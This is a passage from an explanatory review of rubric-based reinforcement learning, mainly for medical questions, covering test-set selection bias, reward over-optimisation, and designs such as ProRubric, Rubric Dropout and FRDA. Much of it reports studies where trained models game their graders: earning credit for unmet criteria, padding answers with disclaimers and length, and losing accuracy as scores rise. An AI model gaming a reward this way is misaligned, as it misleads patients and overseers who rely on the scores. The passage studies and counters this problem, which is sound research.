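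The filter also selects faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to disagree with it, so the question goes into the test set. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a physician reviewed questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the six sources, and found that some were ambiguous and others referred to a missing image or summary. If 2% of the 8,849 questions had a wrong key and all of them went into the test set, they would make up 10% of it, and better reasoning would earn no credit on them.

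An advantage of the filter is that it probably removes many questions that models remember from public sources. The strongest models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer options alone, and all 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Lin and colleagues disclose the screening, call the result a challenge set and publish the panel's scores.

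### Chance and the missing correlation

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average and 10% of ten-option questions, like the one about the therapist, so chance accuracy on a mixture of the two is at most 25%. The untrained 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models all scored between 24% and 25%, so they may have done little better than guessing. The 4B and 8B ClinMPO models scored clearly above chance but got more than two thirds of the questions wrong.

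The individual answers are harder to explain. The reported totals and significance test for the 8B model imply approximately these numbers of questions:

| | Right after ClinMPO | Wrong after ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 158 | 333 |
| Wrong before training | 404 | 842 |

The trained model answered 32% of the questions correctly, whether or not the untrained model had answered them correctly. It lost 333 correct answers and gained 404. At all four sizes, the correlation between correct answers before and after training was between −0.03 and 0.03.

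Two versions of a model should share at least some knowledge. If both knew the answers to the same 5% of questions and guessed independently on the rest, the correlation at 8B would be about 0.12, well outside the sampling error of 0.05. The filter lowers such correlations by removing the easy questions that both versions get right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT models had correlations of 0.28 to 0.39 with the untrained models on the same test. ClinMPO started from those SFT models, with a KL penalty to keep it near them, yet the similarity disappeared.

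Lin and colleagues interpret this as a substantial reorganisation of the model's responses. A less favourable reading is that the models mostly guess on these questions, and that SFT preserves the habits behind the guesses while ClinMPO replaces them. Mismatched question records would also produce a correlation of zero, but a mismatch seems unlikely because the clinicians' accuracy scores rose most on the questions that the records list as corrected.

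Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually has more consistent effects. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined 18 post-training runs on competition mathematics and found that largely the same rarely solved problems improved in separate runs from the same base model. Repeating ClinMPO training from the same SFT model would show whether its 404 new correct answers are equally stable. If a second run produced a different set of about 400 new correct answers, most of the new answers would be lucky guesses.

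### Comparisons with less selection bias

Comparisons among trained models of the same size are least affected by the choice of test questions, because none of these models voted on the panel and all started from the same untrained model. Some bias may remain against the SFT models, because they kept more of the untrained model's answers, including its mistakes.

The comparison between ClinMPO and GRPO with the simpler reward is the most informative because the two share their SFT starting point, training questions and update rule, and differ only in the reward. ClinMPO answered 8, 17, 31 and 23 more questions correctly than GRPO at the four sizes, from smallest to largest. These differences are small. The lead of 31 at 4B would be significant at the usual 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 250 questions. For comparison, the 4B models before and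 after ClinMPO training differed in this way on about 690.

Lin and colleagues report one trained model for each setting. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training runs, after one of their self-training methods changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. Variation of that size could easily explain differences of one or two points between methods.

The training questions also put the simpler reward at a disadvantage. The panel's totals imply that the untrained 8B model already answered about 92% of them correctly. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight answers would be all correct and so produce no update under the simpler reward, and SFT on the same questions probably raised that share. ClinRM can still rank correct answers by their explanations. If the clinical scores barely differ within such a group, clarity and organisation determine the update, which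 fits the clinicians' finding that clarity improved most.

ClinMPO's lead could therefore come from the clinical content of its reward or from having more groups to learn from. Training with both methods on questions the policy answers correctly about half the time would help separate the two explanations, because the simpler reward would then rarely produce ties.

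## How models raise the score without meeting the standard

GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. The scorer may be giving answers credit for criteria they do not meet. Even if the scorer applies the criteria perfectly, they may leave out something that matters.

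The scorer that detected only the word "allergies" gave some answers credit they had not earned. A better scorer would correct that mistake, but not a gap in the criteria. Suppose a reply to the man with chest pain meets the hospital's three criteria by asking about allergies and bleeding, naming a heart attack and telling him to call an ambulance. But it runs to 1,500 words, mentions the ambulance only in the ninth paragraph and recommends a dangerous dose of another drug. Even the best scorer would give it full marks, because the criteria do not cover length, order or other drugs.

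### Why more training can make answers worse

Researchers measured this problem in learned reward models before rubrics became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It had 6 billion parameters and chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then supplied the reward for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The proxy scores kept climbing, but the gold scores rose, peaked and fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed the curve

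$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and falls to zero when $d$ is 12.2. Reducing $\beta$ by a sixth moves the peak to $d = 7.4$ and raises the peak gain to 2.5.

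In these experiments $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

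How far a policy can safely move depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes a level that grows with $\log M$, further movement gains nothing and risks a decline. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although these experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and did not use GRPO. For an institution with a few thousand expert comparisons, the useful part of training is therefore likely to be short, and collecting ten times as many would extend it only modestly.

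Training against a judge with a rubric produces the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, also graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

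| Model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

For the 8B model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. A constant bias against the model's style would have lowered the stronger judge's scores throughout, but would not have made them start to fall. Nearly all of the errors by the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the model. At step 600 it rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger judge accepted. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

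### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the scorer's errors from gaps in the criteria. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another, with otherwise identical settings, used gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI.

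A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

To track hacking during training, they defined an exploitation rate: the share of newly credited criteria that the answer does not really meet. They calculated it every 25 steps on 300 test questions per field. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With rubric weights $w_{ik}$,

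$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}.$$

An invented rubric for the chest-pain question shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | 5 | met | met | 3 |
| Names a heart attack | 4 | not met | met | 3 |
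| Asks about allergies and bleeding | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Reassuring tone | 1 | not met | met | 1 |

The rate excludes the ambulance criterion because the judge had already credited it. The other three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 8. Only the criterion about allergies and bleeding, with a weight of 3, counts as wrongly credited, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Tone does not count as wrongly credited because the panel must reject a criterion unanimously and one member accepted it. This rule makes the rate a cautious estimate.

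| Exploitation rate | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the whole panel rejected. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

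Part of this rate may be noise in the judging. A judge that scores a criterion inconsistently can reject it at one checkpoint and credit it at the next, even though the answer is no better. As real improvement slows, such cases make up more of the new credit and the rate rises. But random inconsistency would not keep raising the average score. In medicine, the weak judge's score was still rising near the end of training, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts fell from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.360 at step 450.

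The panel is a stand-in for experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members and the two judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The test answers came from older GPT-4 models, which had not trained against any of these judges. The weak judge's deficit of about five points on these answers was a poor guide to how badly it would do once a policy had trained against it.

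HealthBench provided a separate check. GPT-4.1 graded answers to the same 1,000 conversations throughout training:

| Judge used in training | Before training | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4% | 29.3% (step 200) | 27.7% |
| Strong | 21.4% | 31.9% (step 350) | 31.6% |

Under the weak judge, the model lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak (the paper's figure of 25% doesn't match its own scores), but it still finished well above the untrained model. Each combination of field and judge had only one training run, so the exact position of the peaks is uncertain.

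### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Asks about allergies and bleeding | A question about allergies only |
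| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | Explains why he should not drive to hospital | "Call an ambulance now", with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Names a heart attack as a possible cause | "This may be a problem with your heart" |

Although the grading instructions required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, both judges still credited some criteria that were only partly met. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and changed little during training.

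An experiment with errors planted in the reward shows that such errors can lower quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. Depending on the run, the feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. In six of eight settings the policy learned to produce the feature, and its normal score levelled off or fell. Training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

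Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a policy exploits tends to be one that it already produces fairly often and that the judge often accepts. In their runs, this happened only on hard questions, where GRPO's normalisation gives a lone accepted answer a very large advantage.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive, and an institution with confidential data may not be able to use one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, which measures how much the policy's answers still depend on seeing the rubric. Computing it requires only the policy and the rubrics.

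At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to every test question with the rubric in its instructions. It then calculates the probability of those same answers twice, with and without the rubric. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token and $C$ the rubric. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C).$$

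Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is −0.30, so removing the rubric makes each token about 74% as likely, on a geometric average. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −0.62, the gap shrinks to −0.12 and each token is about 89% as likely. The model has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. If the gap stops shrinking, this suggests that the policy is no longer learning to meet the criteria.

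This works only if the policy can write good answers when it sees the rubric, and it could. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave a reward of 0.75 to answers the untrained model wrote with the rubric and 0.25 to those it wrote without it. Answers written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training.

In all four runs the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so under the weak judge it never signalled that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap identified the best checkpoint for the 7B and 14B models, and one 75 steps too early for the 32B model. Choosing a checkpoint this way gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to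 1.81% below when choosing by the training judge's score. The improvement is small, but the method requires no outside model. With 300 test questions it needs 3,000 answers per checkpoint, which an institution can generate on its own hardware.

The gap and the panel's reward both measure progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so neither can show anything the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, which would have been a reason to continue.

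### Criteria that leave something out

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without the rubric.

A separate breakdown leaves out ties and gives slightly different figures. On 432 questions the panel's majority had a clear favourite both times, and on 304 of these (70%) it chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

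| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three panel members found the same pattern, with higher completeness but lower correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

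The instructions for judging without a rubric probably influenced this result. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale also depended on the number of errors, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. These priorities are reasonable for medical advice, since a patient may act on any error. But judges instructed to value thoroughness might have favoured the trained model more often.

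Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to the balance between presence-based and absence-based criteria in the rubrics. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a symptom, a disclaimer or clear wording. An absence-based criterion penalises an error or unwanted content, such as a false medical statement or an invented eligibility rule. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. An expert who can list the facts that a good answer should contain still cannot list every way in which an answer might mislead.

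During training, the share of presence-based criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by each type's weight, the rise added 13.4 points to the reward (14.9 × 0.902) and the fall removed less than 0.2 (2.0 × 0.086). The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4% met, was in the criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

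Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims.

HealthBench rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and the two sets also have different questions.

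A stronger training judge reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4, rating answers without a rubric, scored overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Judging errors and missing criteria can therefore both harm the same model, and a stronger judge reduces only the harm from judging errors.

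### Testing the explanation

If rubrics reward content too much and penalise errors too little, shifting weight to the absence-based criteria should help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same base model and medical questions but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric, following Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions.

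| Reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |

The original rubric again produced a reversal, this time even stronger. The reversal was much milder in science, where the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons. Neither change to the medical rubric helped much. The two added criteria addressed the qualities that had declined by requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct.

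These results do not rule out the explanation, because a criterion that every answer in a group fails has no effect on the update. When answers run to 9,000 characters, all 16 in a group may contain at least one false claim and one unnecessary sentence, and so fail both added criteria. An answer with one error would get the same verdict as an answer with ten. Ryu and colleagues did not report how often the verdicts varied within a group, so this is a conjecture.

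Other researchers blame the step that turns verdicts into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Umer and colleagues argue more generally that training on any single score will favour whichever quality the score is most sensitive to.

The reversal does not always happen. In blind comparisons, people preferred Li and colleagues' safety-trained model and the *PEARL* tutor to the untrained versions. Both projects scored every answer on a few general qualities, whereas the medical rubrics listed specific content for each question. That difference may explain the better results, but the projects also differed in their tasks, models and judges.

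## Reward designs that are harder to game

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests the weighted sum by keeping the criteria fixed and changing only how the judge's verdicts are turned into a reward. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training reward, then graded the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the detailed rubric for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a few general criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

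With the usual weighted sum, the 4B model's average coverage over three runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was to avoid long-winded referrals. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

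The incentive follows from the arithmetic. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Raising any $p_i$ by 0.1 adds the same amount per unit of weight, no matter how hard the criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink water can count as much as a correct decision about urgency, and the model can already write the reminder.

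### Criteria that must hold together

The team's remedy, ProRubric, changes the unit that earns credit. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five dimensions, such as recognising an emergency. It also gives each dimension a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole dimension, such as delaying urgent care. An answer gets credit for a dimension only if it meets every criterion in it and the failure clause does not apply:

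$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,(1-f_k)\prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or avoids the fault, for a penalty), and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies. In practice, the judge reads a description of the dimension and returns a single verdict.

Suppose the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, and leave the failure clauses aside. The expected credit for a dimension is then the product of its probabilities. Each $p_i$ appears in only one product, so the value of raising it is

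$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j.$$

Suppose the hospital has six equally weighted criteria for the man with chest pain, in two dimensions:

| Dimension | Criterion | Probability | Value, weighted sum | Value, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Names a heart attack | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| Emergency | Says to call an ambulance | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.045 |
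| Emergency | Asks about allergies and bleeding | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.360 |
| Communication | Uses plain words | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| Communication | Has a reassuring tone | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| Communication | Explains what the paramedics will do | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.405 |

Grouping more than doubles the value of asking about allergies, the criterion that most answers miss. It also cuts the value of calling an ambulance to about a quarter, because an answer that has already failed the emergency dimension loses nothing more by omitting the ambulance. A vital criterion is therefore safer in a dimension of its own than grouped with one that the policy rarely meets.

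The team checked these incentives without training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and grading them again. The table shows the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
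| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a bare mention of one item raises the score by more than deleting the key advice lowers it. Grouping removes the reward for the mention, and the failure clauses add a substantial penalty for the unnecessary test. However, deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under ProRubric, possibly because many of these answers had already failed the dimension.

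High scores on some dimensions can also offset failure on another. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four dimensions with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the first dimension, urgent assessment, but satisfies the other three still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

### How much appropriateness comes back

The table compares versions of the 4B model, averaged over three runs for each kind of training.

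| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
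| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL weight 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL weight 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. The 8B model scored 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric, so it also stayed well below its starting point. All-or-nothing credit does not seem essential, since partial credit for each dimension worked about as well. So did giving the original checklist one overall grade, a method that Gunjal and colleagues had also found better than a sum.

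Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order. A strong KL penalty preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing learning. ProRubric with a weaker penalty gave a better compromise, whereas the weighted sum with that penalty scored only 27.9 for appropriateness.

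Missing criteria caused part of the loss in appropriateness, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the medical criteria are not to blame. The team added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did, and gave 43.1 with ProRubric. The team treats this as a separate experiment because the new criterion resembles the physicians' own.

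It is also unclear whether ProRubric's answers are better than the untrained model's. When the judges compared the two without a rubric and had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answers in 33% of cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

Plain SFT on the dataset's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did surprisingly well. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 at 4B and 75.6 at 8B, and the main HealthBench score roughly matched ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7 at 4B, and 40.4 against 39.9 at 8B). Using a rubric to select finished answers thus avoided the harm that came from optimising against it. However, SFT damaged other abilities. The 8B model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 42.9% to 31.0%, whereas ProRubric training on science questions raised it to 50.0%. An institution with good example answers should still test SFT before paying for reinforcement learning.

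The team repeated the comparison in other fields, using four general criteria such as avoiding padding and fitting the user's situation:

| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Only writing improved under the weighted sum. Scores fell in science and dialogue, but those results are harder to interpret. Without a rubric, both judges preferred the trained dialogue model to the untrained one. They disagreed about science, where answers became more complete but less focused.

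### Omitting criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues instead remove a random 30% or 50% of each question's criteria from the reward at every step. The rewards for all answers to a question use the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The judge still grades against the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

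Let $\delta_{ik}$ be answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $u_i = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_{ik}$ be the answer's advantage before normalisation. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the mean and variance of what remains are

$$(1-f)\,u_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ik}^2.$$

For example, two answers can both have $u_i = 2$, one from a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other from four criteria with a weight of 1 each, where $\delta = 0.5$ for every criterion. At 50% dropout both average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than broad quality. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

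In the runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the better of the two dropout rates raised late-training scores from the stronger judge by 1.7 to 3.0 points in medicine and 3.4 to 7.0 in science, but hardly changed the peak scores. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% with the full rubric and averaged 30.1% late in training with dropout. Stopping full-rubric training at the right time would therefore have worked at least as well, so dropout is most useful when an institution cannot tell when to stop.

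The medical gains may also be due to chance. The largest came from a 4B run that scored 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% with the full rubric. The science gains are larger, although each comes from one run. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than keeping them all, as did giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most.

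Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. For example, in a medical rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, two of the 16 criteria require the peak age of 2 to 3 years. If three criteria repeat one requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so it removes the requirement 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but 1.1 points lower in an earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

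### Separate competition within each dimension

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examined which qualities decline while the total score rises. They sorted the criteria for chat questions into instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary rubric training, the total kept rising while scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily, because these criteria had too little weight to stop the policy from adding content.

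Their Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA) applies GDPO's separate normalisation to these groups of criteria. It takes an unweighted average of the normalised scores across the dimensions the question's rubric covers, and GRPO then normalises that average as usual.

Suppose a rubric has eight content criteria and one for conciseness, all with the same weight:

| Answer | Content criteria met | Concise | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, FRDA |
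|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | no | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| B | 6 | yes | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| C | 6 | no | −0.45 | −1.31 |
| D | 4 | yes | −1.34 | −0.54 |

FRDA favours B, which is concise and covers most of the content. But it ranks D above C, because one criterion now has as much influence as the other eight combined. A hospital should use FRDA only if it is willing to give every dimension equal weight.

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with FRDA and with Rubric Dropout. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the dropout row shows the better rate for each test.

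| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout | 69.5 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 55.5 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

FRDA did better in chat and science, where a few dimensions had most of the weight, and about equally well in medicine, where the weights were more even. The GPQA gain is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 198 questions. In the ProRubric experiments, the gap between two methods on this test ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three runs. Without normalisation, averaging the dimensions scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, below the weighted sum, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

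Balancing cannot help with a quality that no criterion mentions. For such gaps, Xia and colleagues add the score of a general reward model trained on human preferences, after removing the part that the rubric already predicts. With one rubric dimension $d$ and a preference score $v$, both normalised and with a correlation of $\rho$, the remainder is

$$u = \frac{v-\rho\,d}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, an answer one standard deviation above average on both scores gets 0.5, while an answer one standard deviation above average on preference and one below on the rubric gets 2.0. The method therefore emphasises qualities that people like but the rubric omits. It would also emphasise the reward model's biases, such as favouring long answers.

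On Arena-Hard, training with the preference model alone scored 77.1, compared with 67.4 for the rubric alone. Adding the two rewards gave 78.1, and the new method gave 79.6. Most of the improvement over the rubric alone therefore came from the preference model. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because they found no suitable ready-made preference models for medicine or science.

### Repairing the rubric

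An institution can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but fails the task. For example, an answer that places Paris in Asia might pass a rubric about the capital of France. A second model, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the criteria. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops after three rounds without a change.

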